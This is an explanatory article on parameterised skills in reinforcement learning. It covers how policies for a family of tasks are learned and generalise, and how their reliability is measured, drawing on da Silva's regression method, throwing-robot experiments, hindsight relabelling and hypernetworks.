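# Parameterised skills in reinforcement learning: how they generalise to unseen tasks and how their reliability can be assessed

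## What is a parameterised skill, and what would make one reliable?

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which an agent, such as a robot or a game-playing program, learns by trial and error to act in ways that earn reward. In its basic form, it produces behaviour for one task. A parameterised skill is a learned behaviour for a family of related tasks. It takes a description of a task and produces behaviour for that task, even if the agent never practised it.

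A footballer who has practised a short pass to the left and a long ball to the far post may need a kick in a match with a force and direction she has never combined. To produce it, she uses something like a parameterised skill. In *Learning Parameterized Skills*, da Silva, Konidaris and Barto (2012) used a football-playing agent to introduce the idea. They argued that learning a separate policy for every combination of force and target is infeasible, so the agent should learn good policies for a few specific kicks and use them to build one general skill that it can execute on demand. The skill's reliability depends on whether new kicks land where they should, but "reliability" has several meanings that do not always agree.

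### Tasks, policies and return

The usual model of a single task is a Markov decision process, or MDP. It has a set of states, a set of actions, a rule for how likely each next state is after each action, and a rule for reward. At each time step the agent perceives the state and chooses an action, and one step later the environment produces a numerical reward and a new state (Sutton, Precup and Singh, 1999, *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs*). "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, not on how the agent got there. For a kicking robot, the state might hold the joint angles and the ball's position, the actions might be motor torques, and the reward might rise as the ball lands closer to its target.

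A policy, written π, is a rule for acting that gives the probability of each available action in each state. A policy usually has a fixed form with adjustable numbers, such as the weights of a neural network. These numbers are the policy parameters, θ, and learning a policy means finding good values for them. One complete execution of a policy is a rollout. Two rollouts of the same policy can end differently because balls bounce and motors slip, so researchers judge a policy by its return, J, the expected total reward over a rollout. Many papers shrink later rewards by a discount factor, γ, which keeps the sum finite when a task has no fixed end. If a hit earns 1 and a miss earns 0, the return is the probability of a hit.

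In an older technical sense, a skill is an *option*, which Sutton and his co-authors defined as a course of action that lasts for several steps and has three components: an initiation set of states where it may begin, a policy to follow, and a condition for stopping. In their example of opening a door, the policy reaches for the knob, grasps it and turns it, and the option stops when the door is open. The initiation set limits the option to states in which there is a door, so the policy doesn't have to cover states where nobody would use it. Researchers still use this definition, as Nouri, Mohammadi and Cruz (2026) do in *Demonstration-Free Skill Composition for Navigation and Manipulation*. But an option in the original formulation contains a single policy, so a kicking option has no parameter for where or how hard to kick.

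### From one policy to a family of them

To add that slot, let τ stand for the task parameters, the numbers that say which member of the family the agent should solve. For the footballer these are the force and the coordinates of the target. Let T be the set of all possible τ. Each τ fixes one MDP, and da Silva and his co-authors assume that the MDPs have similar enough dynamics and rewards to count as variations of the same task. A task distribution, P, says how often each task occurs. A parameterised skill is then a function

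Θ : T → ℝᴺ

that takes task parameters and returns the N numbers that fix a policy. The two kinds of parameter are easy to mix up. Task parameters are usually few and have a plain meaning (three metres to the left, say), while policy parameters may be very many, and a single one of them may mean nothing to a human reader. For a task τ the agent computes Θ(τ), loads those numbers into its policy and acts. The aim is to find the Θ that maximises

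∫ P(τ) J(π_Θ(τ), τ) dτ.

For each task, the formula takes the expected reward of the policy that the skill produces for it and weights that reward by how often the task comes up. It then adds up the results over all tasks. The formula does not specify how to find such a Θ from a handful of solved tasks; the 2012 method used regression.

The definition leaves open what τ may alter. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kirk, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) uses a closely related model, the contextual MDP, in which a "context" plays the role of τ. The context stays constant during an episode and can affect everything about the task except the set of actions. In the survey's example of a self-driving car, the destination changes the reward, the location changes the starting conditions, weather and light change what the sensors pick up, and the road surface changes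 how the car responds. The car is given its destination but may have to infer how slippery the road is. A parameterised skill in the strict sense needs the task parameters as an input, so a property that nobody measures cannot be one of them.

Many recent systems write the skill as one policy with an extra input, π(a | s, g), where g describes the task. Nouri and colleagues do this for a navigation skill, where g includes a target cell in a grid. This formulation is the same idea in a different notation, since fixing g gives an ordinary policy for that one task.

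### Fixed robust policies and parameterised actions

If a single θ replaces Θ(τ) in the objective, the objective describes one policy for all tasks. Such a policy still reacts to the state, but it receives no description of the task. Schnitzer, Abate and Parker (2024), in *Certifiably Robust Policies for Uncertain Parametric Environments*, give the example of a drone that must reach a landing zone past obstacles in winds that vary and are hard to observe. In light wind, a short route between the obstacles is safe. A robust policy may take a longer route around them in all conditions, which is overcautious in light wind but still likely to get the drone to the landing zone in strong wind.

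Whether a single policy is good enough depends on what varies between tasks. One cautious route can work in many wind conditions, but no single kick can reach both corner flags. In principle, the best Θ scores at least as well as the best single policy, because Θ is allowed to return the same θ for every task. But learning does not always find the best Θ. *Inferring Behavior-Specific Context Improves Zero-Shot Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) refers to earlier findings that direct access to the task description does not always help an agent, and treats the best way to supply it as an open question.

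The other neighbour is the parameterised action. Masson, Ranchod and Konidaris (2015), in *Reinforcement Learning with Parameterized Actions*, define it as a discrete action that carries a vector of continuous parameters. Their simulated striker has kick-to(x, y), which sends the ball towards a point on the field, and shoot-goal(h), which aims at a position along the goal line. At each step the agent chooses an action and then its parameters, so the policy splits into two factors:

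π(a, x | s) = π_d(a | s) · π_a(x | s).

Here π_d picks the kind of action a and π_a picks its parameters x. *Context-Sensitive Abstractions for Reinforcement Learning with Parameterized Actions* (Nayyar, Shah and Srivastava, 2025) uses the example of driving, where the agent chooses whether to accelerate, brake or turn, and how hard or how far.

In a parameterised task, τ is set at the start of the episode and the agent cannot change it, whereas with a parameterised action the agent chooses the parameters itself and may choose new ones at the next step. The two can be combined. Masson and colleagues point out that once an agent has learned to kick a ball to any position τ, a higher-level decision-maker can use that skill as the action kick-to(τ). The decision-maker may be another learned policy or a planner. In the navigation system of Nouri and colleagues, it is a hand-written plan that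 calls one skill to go to a cell and another to cross a doorway in one of four directions.

The term "parameterised skill" is not used consistently. *Empowering LLMs with Parameterized Skills for Adversarial Long-Horizon Planning* (2025) uses it for a predefined function such as attack, with slots for the attacker, the target and the coordinates, and studies how to choose among such functions. In the terms above, those are parameterised actions. Whether an agent chooses the right call and whether the underlying behaviour works for every value in the slots are separate questions, so a result about one does not establish the other.

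### Three meanings of "reliable"

The most common standard is the objective itself, the average return over the task distribution, which is how Kirk and colleagues define performance on a collection of tasks. It suits an agent that meets many tasks and can tolerate a failure, because good results on some tasks make up for bad results on others. But averaging can also hide the bad results, and *How Generalizable Is My Behavior Cloning Policy?* (2024) warns that a high expected reward can go with a long tail of low rewards.

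A user who cares about the tail can set a threshold c and ask for the probability that the skill reaches it on a task τ drawn from P, that is, the probability that J(π_Θ(τ), τ) ≥ c. Schnitzer and colleagues use the complement, the probability that performance falls below c, which they call the violation risk. They define it for one fixed policy, but the same definition applies to a policy that varies with the task. The risk never falls as c rises, so a figure for the risk is meaningless without the threshold.

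The strictest standard is acceptable performance on every task. *Invariant Policy Learning* (2021) quantifies this as the "robust policy value", the worst expected reward over a set of environments. This value doesn't depend on how likely each task is, so a rare task in the set counts as much as a common one.

The table below gives invented success rates for two kicking skills on five equally likely targets.

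| | Target 1 | Target 2 | Target 3 | Target 4 | Target 5 | Average | Targets at 75% or better | Targets at 90% or better | Worst target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skill A | 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 80% |
| Skill B | 95% | 95% | 95% | 95% | 40% | 84% | 4 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 40% |

Skill B has the better average and skill A has the better worst case. On a random target, A is more likely to reach 75 per cent and B is more likely to reach 90 per cent, so which is more likely to do well depends on the threshold. The criterion in *How Generalizable Is My Behavior Cloning Policy?* would not rank this pair, because it places one distribution of performance above another only if the comparison has the same result at every threshold.

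A success rate pooled over random tasks cannot distinguish a skill that sometimes misses everywhere from one whose misses are concentrated in one place. Suppose someone draws a random target, lets the skill kick once and records a hit or a miss. Over many repetitions, A scores 80 per cent and B 84, the same as their averages. To see the difference, a tester has to repeat rollouts on the same task.

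The averages also depend on the targets being equally likely. If target 5 came up in more than about 27 per cent of kicks, with the other four sharing the rest, skill A would have the better average too. But changing the weights can't always make the average favour the dependable skill. Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020), in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, constructed a case where no weights do so. One policy scores 75 in each of five environments, where 75 counts as success. Five rival policies each score 100 in four environments and 0 in the other, and each fails in a different environment. In every environment the rivals average 80, so under any weighting at least one of them averages 80 or more and beats the policy that never fails.

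Judging policies by their worst case also has a flaw, which a simple example from Dennis and colleagues shows. One policy scores 0 in both of two environments. Another scores 100 in the first and −1 in the second, where no policy can succeed. The first policy is useless but ranks higher because its worst score is better. Dennis and colleagues prefer to compare policies by regret, the gap between what a policy achieves in an environment and what the best policy could have achieved there. For a skill, "acceptable on every task" should mean every task that some policy can solve, because otherwise a single impossible target will make all skills look equally bad.

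### New tasks, inside and outside the distribution

All three standards refer to a set of tasks or a distribution over them, and the agent practises only some of those tasks, called its example tasks. The tester draws held-out tasks only for testing and never uses them for learning or for choosing between skills. Performance is zero-shot if the agent attempts the new task without further learning on it. Kirk and colleagues define the generalisation gap as performance on the training tasks minus performance on the test tasks, and they warn against reading too much into a small gap. A policy that acts at random will probably have a gap of zero because it performs equally badly on both sets of tasks.

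A task can be "new" in two quite different ways. In the milder case, it comes from the same distribution as the examples. If the footballer practises on targets picked at random from one half of the pitch, another random target in that half is new in this sense. When task parameters are continuous, exact repeats almost never happen, so practically every task drawn is new. Similarly, in Procgen, a set of game levels, the agent trains on 200 randomly generated levels and then faces the full range of levels that the same generator can produce. In this milder case, a sample of tasks carries statistical information about the rest, and proved bounds rely on that information.

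The harder case is when new tasks come from a different distribution than the training tasks. Practice may have covered distances only up to 30 metres when a match requires 50. Or the targets may all be familiar but occur in different proportions, as in the calculation with target 5, which changes the average and the risk of falling below a threshold, but not the worst case. A planner that chooses the skill's parameters can cause such a shift without anyone intending it. It also affects the state in which the skill starts. Nouri and colleagues note that a chain of skills works reliably only if each one stops in a state from which the next can begin. Even then, if five skills each succeed 95 per cent of the time and their failures are independent, the whole sequence succeeds only about 77 per cent of the time.

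The move from simulation to a physical robot is the best-known case of tasks that come from outside the training setting. *Latent Imagination for Parameterized Action Spaces* (2026) states that success rates on simulated benchmarks are not evidence that a learned controller is safe on a physical system, which needs verification and safeguards while it runs.

In either situation, a guarantee about new tasks requires some assumption connecting them to old ones. Kirk and colleagues consider it almost certainly impossible to prove anything about learning performance from the structure of a contextual MDP alone, because one can design families of tasks in which the examples reveal nothing about the next task. Da Silva and colleagues assume smoothness, meaning that if the target moves a little, the policy parameters that hit it should also change only a little, except at certain places where the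 agent needs a different kind of throw or kick.

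## How do a few solved tasks yield a policy for a new one?

If good policies vary smoothly with the task, the policies for solved tasks are like points on a curve, and an agent can estimate the policies between them. Da Silva and colleagues' 2012 method uses this idea. The agent solves a small sample of tasks in the ordinary way, one at a time, then fits the skill, Θ, to their solutions. The solutions may not all lie on the same curve, so the method needs one precaution.

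### The four steps

The agent draws tasks from the task distribution and searches for a good policy for each one. This gives it a list of pairs, each containing a task's parameters τ and the policy parameters θ that solved it.

Next, the agent looks at the solutions alone, as points in a space with N dimensions, one for each policy parameter. Da Silva and colleagues expect these points to occupy very little of that space. A target on a flat board can move only sideways and up or down, so if the solutions vary smoothly with the target, they should form a two-dimensional surface, or manifold, even when N is 37. Some tasks may need a different kind of movement from others, and then the solutions fall on several disconnected surfaces. The agent estimates the number of surfaces, D, and labels each solved task with the surface that holds its solution.

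It trains a classifier, χ, on those labels to predict the surface from the task parameters. These parameters are the classifier's only input, since a new task has no solution yet.

The last step is regression, which means fitting a function that estimates a number from examples. For each surface the agent fits N separate regressions, one for each policy parameter, which makes N × D in total. The finished skill is

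Θ(τ) = (Φ_{χ(τ),1}(τ), …, Φ_{χ(τ),N}(τ)),

where Φ_{i,j} is the regression for policy parameter j on surface i. For a new target, χ picks a surface, and that surface's regressions supply the numbers for the policy.

Fitting the parameters separately assumes that, for any given task, they are roughly independent of one another. If a slower swing needs a later release, small errors in two separate regressions could leave the swing speed and release time mismatched. Da Silva and colleagues suggest predicting all the parameters jointly with a single regression in such cases.

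### Why a regression must not mix the surfaces

A simple launcher shows what can go wrong. Suppose it throws a ball at 10 metres per second over flat ground, without air resistance, and its only policy parameter is the launch angle α. The ball lands at a distance

d = v² sin(2α) / g,

where v is the launch speed and g is the acceleration due to gravity, 9.8 metres per second squared. At 30° the ball lands about 8.8 metres away. At 60° it goes higher and lands in the same place. The average of these two correct answers is 45°, which sends the ball about 10.2 metres, almost 1.4 metres too far. In fact 45° is the angle that throws the ball farthest, so no other angle would overshoot the target by more.

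A regression that blends neighbouring examples can average policies that each work into one that fails. In his 2015 doctoral thesis on parameterised skills, Da Silva describes a robot arm with two joints that can reach an object with either of two sets of joint angles, but misses it completely with their average. He raises this as an objection to a simpler technique, which interpolates between the policies of the nearest few solved tasks. Copying the policy of the single nearest task would avoid the averaging, but the number of examples needed to cover the task space evenly grows exponentially with the number of task parameters.

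Sorting the solutions by surface doesn't fully remove the danger. The classifier's only input is the task, and da Silva and colleagues fit each surface's regressions to the tasks that the classifier assigns to it. This works if the solutions use one kind of throw for targets on the left and another for targets on the right, but it fails if the search happened to return 30° for one target and 60° for its neighbour, because no boundary between targets would then separate the low throws from the high ones. The examples therefore have to be consistent. Starting each search from the solution to an earlier task probably helps, since the search is then more likely to stay with the same kind of throw. Da Silva and colleagues did this in their experiment, although they gave speed as the reason.

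### Throwing darts in simulation

The experiment used a simulated arm in a room 4 metres wide and 3 metres high. The arm had three links but only one motor, at the second joint, so it had to swing to build momentum for some throws. A target could be anywhere on the walls or ceiling, and its two coordinates were the task parameters.

In the dart experiment, the policy was a dynamic movement primitive, a standard way of describing a smooth movement with a modest set of numbers. It uses the equation of a damped spring, which pulls the system towards a goal value, and adds an adjustable term that bends the path. This term had 35 weights, each shaping one stretch of the movement. The goal value and the moment of release brought the total to 37 policy parameters.

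To solve an example task, da Silva and colleagues used a policy search called PoWER (policy learning by weighting exploration with the returns), which Kober presents in his doctoral thesis as a method for learning single motor skills. The arm repeats a throw with small random changes to the policy parameters, and the algorithm shifts the parameters towards the changes that worked best. Da Silva and colleagues updated the parameters after every 20 throws and stopped the search as soon as a dart landed within 5 centimetres of the target.

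Da Silva and colleagues solved the task in this way for 60 randomly placed targets to study the shape of the policy space. They analysed the solutions with ISOMAP, an algorithm that estimates the distances between points, measured along the surface they lie on, and then checks how few dimensions can reproduce those distances. Two dimensions were enough, as they had expected because the task has two parameters. The solutions lay on two separate surfaces, one for targets to the left of the arm and one for targets to the right, with a jump at targets directly overhead. In his thesis, da Silva adds that the two kinds of throw were mirror images of each other.

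They then trained skills on different numbers of examples and compared the predicted policy parameters with those of known good solutions. After 6 examples the predictions were within 6 per cent, and from about 15 examples the error settled at around 3 per cent. These figures are averages over 15 new tasks, so a few unusual targets could have moved them noticeably.

Errors in the policy parameters are also an imperfect measure of accuracy. In the launcher example, an error of one degree at 45° moves the landing point by less than a centimetre, but the same error at 15° moves it by about 30 centimetres. The same problem may arise with a 37-entry policy vector, where a small error in the moment of release could do more damage than a larger error in one of the weights. A throw that hits the target with a different movement can also count as a large error.

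For this reason da Silva and colleagues also ran the predicted policies and measured where the darts landed. The average miss was 70 centimetres with 10 examples and 30 centimetres with 24. They consider 70 centimetres reasonable, given that the targets could be anywhere along 10 metres of wall and ceiling. But for every practised target, the search had found a policy that missed by no more than 5 centimetres, so even with 24 examples the generalisation gap was at least 25 centimetres.

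The skill was more useful as a starting point for further practice. From scratch, the agent needed an average of 22 policy updates to land a dart within 5 centimetres of a new target. It needed 4 when it started from the policy predicted by a skill trained on 9 examples, and 2 when the skill was trained on 20 or more. At 20 throws per update, that is about 440, 80 and 40 throws. Learning from scratch is a weak baseline, though, because an agent that has solved some targets could also start from the solution to a nearby one, much as da Silva and colleagues did when they collected their examples. The experiment does not show how much of the reduction would remain in that comparison.

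The small numbers of examples also need a qualification, because Da Silva and colleagues chose a simple linear classifier after seeing that a straight boundary separated the two surfaces. Someone with only six solved tasks would have had much less reason to choose it. The researchers acknowledge that methods for finding the shape of a policy space usually need dense samples, which could mean solving an unreasonable number of tasks.

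### Adjusting a few settings of one movement

The dart skill had to predict every number in the policy. *Reinforcement learning to adjust parametrized motor primitives to new situations* (Kober, Wilhelm and colleagues, 2012) instead keeps the basic form of a movement and adjusts only a few global settings, called meta-parameters. A movement primitive has six: the starting position and velocity, the goal and the velocity at the goal, the amplitude, and the duration. In the paper's table-tennis task, the previous phase of the stroke determines the starting position and velocity. Changing the goal lets the robot hit the ball in a different place or with a different orientation, changing the duration alters the timing, and changing the velocity at the goal sends the ball to another part of the opponent's side.

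The robot learns which settings, or meta-parameters, suit each situation through a form of regression that gives more weight to better-rewarded attempts. According to da Silva and colleagues, the method estimates an average value for each meta-parameter and how uncertain that prediction is for the task at hand. Their own 2012 skill returns a single policy without an uncertainty estimate. Such an estimate could show a user where the examples are too sparse to trust, but it can be wrong if the regression model is wrong, so it does not guarantee where the ball will land.

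Kober and colleagues applied the method to darts, table tennis and ball throwing, using several physical robots, including an industrial arm and a humanoid. They note that a movement primitive ensures that the planned movement is stable but cannot guarantee that the robot will carry it out stably.

With so few numbers to predict, the regression has fewer chances to make errors, but the range of behaviour is narrower. Da Silva points out that a tennis player uses different trajectories for forehand and backhand strokes, and that a single primitive with one set of weights can't represent both. The goal of a movement can also differ from the goal of the task. In throwing, for example, the place where the ball should land doesn't directly specify where the hand should finish.

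### A humanoid robot and some plastic bottles

Two years after the dart experiment, da Silva, Baldassarre and colleagues (2014) tested the four-step method on a physical robot in *Learning Parameterized Motor Skills on a Humanoid Robot*. They used the iCub, a humanoid about the size of a three-and-a-half-year-old child. Its task was to throw plastic balls at bottles that could stand anywhere on a board 90 centimetres square, on the floor in front of it.

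The researchers recorded an overhand throw by guiding the robot's body through it, so the robot did not have to discover throwing. They then defined 7 policy parameters that modified this throw, compared with 37 for the simulated arm. These included how fast the torso turned and how far the elbow extended.

They also used a stricter test for example solutions. They accepted a policy only if it hit its target four times out of five, because a single hit on a real robot may be luck. A policy can still pass by luck: one that hits half the time has a 19 per cent chance of at least four hits in five throws, and a search tries many policies.

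Practice on a physical robot is expensive, so da Silva and colleagues also used the misses. A throw that misses its target still shows how to hit the spot where the ball lands, so the agent can add it to its list with the landing point as the task. However, a miss could come from the wrong surface and bring back the averaging problem. They therefore accepted a reused throw only if the distance between its policy parameters and the solutions already on the relevant surface was less than a set fraction of that surface's diameter.

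A failed attempt can be reused this way only if we can tell which task it would have solved. A throw that misses its target would have solved the task of hitting the spot where the ball landed. Da Silva says this may not work for balancing a pole under different strengths of gravity, because a policy that drops the pole under one gravity might not balance it under another.

For the regressions, the researchers used polynomials in the target's position. The degree was the base-2 logarithm of the number of examples on the surface, rounded down, so four examples allowed a degree of 2 and eight allowed 3. Without a limit like this, a flexible curve could pass through every example and still swing wildly between them.

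An analysis of 30 solved targets again found two surfaces, one for throws to the left and one for throws to the right. This was partly because the robot had to throw overhand with its right hand, and targets on the far left required a different torso movement.

After about 8 examples, the average distance between the ball's landing point and a new target fell to 6 centimetres, without any practice on that target. Da Silva and colleagues chose 6 centimetres as their standard because it was the diameter of a bottle, and throws that missed by that much could still knock one over on average. They also compared the skill with reusing the policy of the nearest solved target, a kind of comparison the dart experiment lacked, and the skill's average miss was smaller throughout. This is better evidence than the comparison with learning from scratch that the regressions contribute something.

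The average miss of 6 centimetres doesn't establish the researchers' claim that the robot could by this point hit any region 6 centimetres square on the board. The same average could include many throws that missed by 10 or 15 centimetres, or one part of the board where most throws failed. The researchers checked the predicted policy parameters on 35 new targets, but they do not say how many targets they used to calculate the average miss. To show that the skill met the standard everywhere on the board, they would have had to report how often throws landed within 6 centimetres of the target and where the others landed.

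Physical throwing robots are not routinely tested at many new positions. *Data efficient Robotic Object Throwing with Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes an earlier method that was meant to generalise to arbitrary target positions, but whose real-world experiments showed results for only two. In *Rapid On-Robot Learning for Dynamic Manipulation Skills* (2026), a juggling robot's throws take a release position, a landing position and a duration as parameters, but the researchers chose the positions by hand, six for each arm. Success at these positions does not show how a robot would perform at positions between them.

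### When solutions vary smoothly, and when they don't

The method assumes that nearby tasks have nearby solutions. In his thesis, da Silva argues for this by considering a policy that usually reaches a certain goal. If its parameters change so little that it still produces almost the same distribution of paths, the new paths will end near the old goal. Small changes to the policy therefore lead to neighbouring goals. He also infers the converse, that an agent can reach neighbouring goals by making small changes to its policy.

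This is most plausible when the policy is a smooth function of its parameters and the tasks differ only in the goal. The reversal is the weaker part of the argument, because a smooth relation may not have a smooth inverse. The launcher's landing distance changes smoothly with its angle, yet most distances can be reached from two angles. Even if the launcher always uses the lower angle, that angle doesn't change at a constant rate with distance. Moving the target from 5.0 to 5.2 metres requires less than 0.7° of extra angle, but moving it from 10.0 to 10.2 metres requires almost 5°. No angle reaches targets just beyond 10.2 metres. A regression fitted to targets in the middle of the range would therefore predict the wrong angles near the maximum distance.

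For this launcher the harm would be limited, since a small error in the angle barely reduces the distance near the maximum. A user needs the predicted policy to keep performing well on tasks between the examples, and smooth policy parameters are only indirect evidence that it will. Smoothness assumptions can also support proofs about a particular unseen task, but here they only justify fitting the regressions.

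Some tasks call for an abrupt change of method. Da Silva's example is a horse, which walks below about 4 miles per hour, trots from about 5 and gallops as it approaches 12. The speed can rise steadily, but the pattern of leg movements switches. The classifier is meant to handle such switches, but it is least dependable close to them, where a small error in the boundary assigns a task to the wrong surface. The resulting policy may be quite unsuitable, as a galloping pattern would be at walking speed. If the band of affected tasks is narrow, an average over random tasks will barely reflect these failures, so a tester would have to place targets near the boundary on purpose.

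The number of surfaces can also depend on the order of practice. Da Silva describes two tasks, A and B, where small adjustments can turn a solution to A into a solution to B but not the reverse. Suppose the agent starts each new search from a point suggested by its unfinished skill. If it practises A first, the search for B starts from A's solution and ends close to it, so both solutions lie on one surface. If it practises B first, the search for A starts from an unhelpful point and may end at a quite different solution, in which case the analysis gives two surfaces.

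This makes the smooth surfaces in the dart experiment harder to interpret. Later searches there also started from earlier solutions, which tends to keep solutions close together, so some of the smoothness may have come from how the researchers collected the examples. That does no harm if the throws hit their targets, but another search procedure might not produce equally smooth solutions for the same tasks. The researchers also chose the practice targets at random. In *Active Learning of Parameterized Skills*, da Silva, Konidaris and Barto developed a way for the agent to choose them itself.

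Each unnecessary surface needs its own regressions and leaves fewer examples for the others. Dividing eight examples evenly among four surfaces instead of two reduces the number per surface from four to two. Da Silva suggested that an agent could merge two surfaces if either would work equally well for many tasks, but left the design of such a procedure to future work.

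## How can one neural network cover a whole family of tasks?

The 2012 method solves its example tasks one at a time and then fits a mapping to the solutions. A neural network can instead learn from all the tasks together if it receives the task parameters as input alongside the state. It then uses the same weights for every task. Da Silva and colleagues considered this option in 2012 and argued against it, but some of their reasons are more convincing today than others.

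### A value function with a goal as input

Many reinforcement learning methods learn an action-value function, Q(s, a), which estimates how much reward the agent will collect if it takes action a in state s and acts well afterwards. An agent with an accurate Q can pick the action with the highest value, so it needs no separate policy. In *Universal Value Function Approximators*, Schaul, Horgan and colleagues (2015) added the goal as an input, giving Q(s, a, g). They distinguish a goal, which changes only the reward, from a task, which may also change how the environment responds to actions.

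The simplest version joins the state and the goal into one long input. In the other version, one network turns the state into a short list of numbers, φ(s), a second network turns the goal into a list of the same length, ψ(g), and the value is their dot product:

V(s, g) = φ₁(s)ψ₁(g) + … + φₙ(s)ψₙ(g).

To train this version, Schaul and colleagues arranged known values in a table with a row for each state and a column for each goal. They found n numbers for each row and column whose products roughly reproduced the table, then trained the two networks to output those numbers. On a small grid world, this two-step method was about ten times faster than training the whole system at once. A new goal has no column in the table, but ψ can still compute numbers for it from the goal's description. This works if goals with similar descriptions have similar columns.

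In one test, the researchers used a random half of the positions in a grid world as training goals, and the network gave useful values for the other half. A harder test used a four-room maze, with the training goals in three rooms and the test goals in the fourth. The resulting policy scored 24 ± 8 on a scale where random behaviour scores 0 and optimal behaviour scores 100. Even this test was favourable, because the network had been trained on the fourth room's positions as states, though never as goals, and it shared features between states and goals.

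In both tests the researchers supplied the correct values for training. When the network had to learn from its own estimates, training could become unstable, and the policies fell short of optimal. Even so, a network already trained on some goals performed well on new ones after about 1,000 further samples, whereas a network trained from scratch needed about 100,000.

### Turning a failure into a success at another goal

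A goal input doesn't help much if the agent almost never reaches a goal. When every miss gets the same penalty, the agent can't learn from the reward which attempts came close. The iCub robot avoided this problem by treating a missed throw as a solution for the spot where the ball landed. *Hindsight Experience Replay* (Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) turns the same principle into a general method for neural networks. The agent stores each step of an episode with the goal it was pursuing, then stores it again with a goal it reached later, recalculating the reward.

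One test problem uses a row of bits, each 0 or 1. Each action flips one bit, and the agent has to reach a target pattern. Suppose there are three bits, the agent starts at 000 and its goal is 110. An action earns 0 if it produces the goal and −1 if it doesn't.

| Step | State | Action | Next state | Reward for goal 110 | Reward for goal 111 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 000 | flip bit 3 | 001 | −1 | −1 |
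| 2 | 001 | flip bit 2 | 011 | −1 | −1 |
| 3 | 011 | flip bit 1 | 111 | −1 | 0 |

The episode gives three penalties when the goal is 110, without showing which action was wrong. The same actions reach 111 in the fewest possible steps. The network learns from the last row that flipping bit 1 in state 011 achieves goal 111, and later updates pass that value back to the two earlier flips. Because the goal is an input, what the network learns about 111 can also improve its choices for 110, which it has never reached.

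Without relabelling, the learning algorithm could solve this problem for at most 13 bits. With relabelling, it easily solved it for 50 bits, which have about 10¹⁵ possible patterns, so the agent could have practised only a tiny fraction of them. The problem is unusually regular, though, because the right action is always to flip a bit that differs from the goal.

Andrychowicz and colleagues also trained a simulated robot arm to push a box, slide a puck, and pick up a box and move it to a target. The standard learner solved all three tasks almost perfectly with relabelling and none without it. The best version relabelled each step with four or eight outcomes from later in the same episode. On a physical robot, the pick-and-place policy succeeded in two of five trials, because it had trained on exact box positions and failed when the camera's estimates were slightly wrong. After retraining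 with noise in the observations, it succeeded in all five. Five trials cannot show high reliability, since a policy that works 60 per cent of the time has an 8 per cent chance of succeeding in all five.

Relabelling, like the reuse of the iCub's missed throws, requires that the agent can tell which goal a state satisfies and that changing the goal does not change the environment's dynamics. It also needs an off-policy learner, which can learn from actions chosen by a different policy. *Hindsight policy gradients* (2017) extends the idea to policy gradient algorithms by weighting old experience according to how probable it would be under the policy being trained.

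Relabelling can also introduce errors when outcomes depend partly on chance. If wind carries a weak kick to the far post, relabelling stores it as a successful kick to the far post. The many weak kicks that fell short get other labels, so the network may overestimate how often a weak kick reaches the far post.

### The four objections from 2012

Da Silva and colleagues' first objection to putting the task parameters in the state was that learning would be slow, because the parameters stay constant throughout an episode and each rollout covers only one task. Relabelling largely solves this problem when the parameters describe a goal, because one rollout then provides examples for several goals. In the robot-arm experiments, agents with relabelling even learned faster when the goal varied between episodes than when it stayed the same. The objection still applies to parameters such as gravity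 or limb length, which change the dynamics and rule out simple relabelling.

They also expected the policy or value function to need more basis functions, which simpler methods add together to approximate a function. A deep network learns its own basis functions, so nobody has to work out in advance how the task parameters interact with the state. The added complexity remains, and Schaul and colleagues warned that it might require a rich model such as a deep network. But the network can be fairly small. Those for the simulated robot arm had three hidden layers of 64 units each.

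An agent can now learn policies for sample tasks in parallel and combine them afterwards, so another objection, that this was impossible, no longer holds. For the video game Ms. Pac-Man, Schaul and colleagues trained separate value functions, each for eating one particular pellet, on the same stream of experience. They fitted a single network to 29 of them, and its value maps for five other pellets resembled the separately learned ones.

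The last objection was that a single policy has no simple way to adapt when the distribution of tasks changes. Neither deep networks nor relabelling has removed this difficulty. Schaul and colleagues showed that further training on new goals can be quick, but not that the network still performs well on the old ones. Mankowitz, Žídek and colleagues (2018), in *Unicorn*, designed an agent of this general kind for continual learning, where tasks grow more complex as the agent becomes more competent. But the objection was always a weak argument for the 2012 method, because da Silva and colleagues listed changing task distributions as an open problem for their own skill too. They could resample their solved tasks and rebuild the skill if they knew the new distribution exactly, but they had no general remedy for an unknown change.

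### A network that outputs the policy

A hypernetwork is a neural network that outputs the weights of another network. If it takes a task description as input and outputs the weights of a policy network, it has the same form as Θ.

A single linear layer shows how this can differ from an extra input. If x is the state, a layer that takes both inputs computes

y = Wx + Uτ + b.

Changing τ adds the same amount to the output in every state. The layer therefore cannot make an agent lean left in response to a bump in one task and right in another. A hypernetwork makes the weights themselves depend on the task,

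y = W(τ)x + b(τ),

so the response to the bump can reverse. A deeper network with τ as an input can represent the same reversal, but it has to build it up from several layers.

Rezaei-Shoshtari, Morissette and colleagues (2022), in *Hypernetworks for Zero-shot Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, compared the two designs on three simulated bodies: a running cheetah, a walker and a finger that spins an object. The task parameters were the desired speed, the length of a body part, or both. For each task the researchers trained an ordinary agent for a million steps and recorded ten rollouts of its final policy. The hypernetwork then learned to output a policy π and an action-value function Q that matched these records, by reducing the error

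(π(s) − a*)² + (Q(s, a*) − q*)²,

where a* is the trained agent's action in state s and q* is its value. A further term kept the policy and the values consistent with each other.

This error compares actions and values, whereas the 2012 method fitted its regressions directly to the policy parameters. The difference matters for neural networks because two networks can behave identically with very different weights, for instance if they have the same hidden units in a different order. Averaging their weights may produce a useless network. The hypernetwork can learn to output any weights that reproduce the right actions. But it may still average the actions if neighbouring tasks have incompatible solutions, such as the launcher's low and high throws.

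The fairest comparison was with a network that took the task parameters as an input and had the same data, targets and consistency term. The researchers randomly assigned 85 per cent of the tasks to training and the rest to testing, and repeated this with five random seeds. They report that the hypernetwork did clearly better than this network on the held-out tasks for all three bodies, whether the speed, the body or both varied, and in many cases came close to an agent trained on the task itself. It also beat a method that had to infer the task from experience, but that method had less information.

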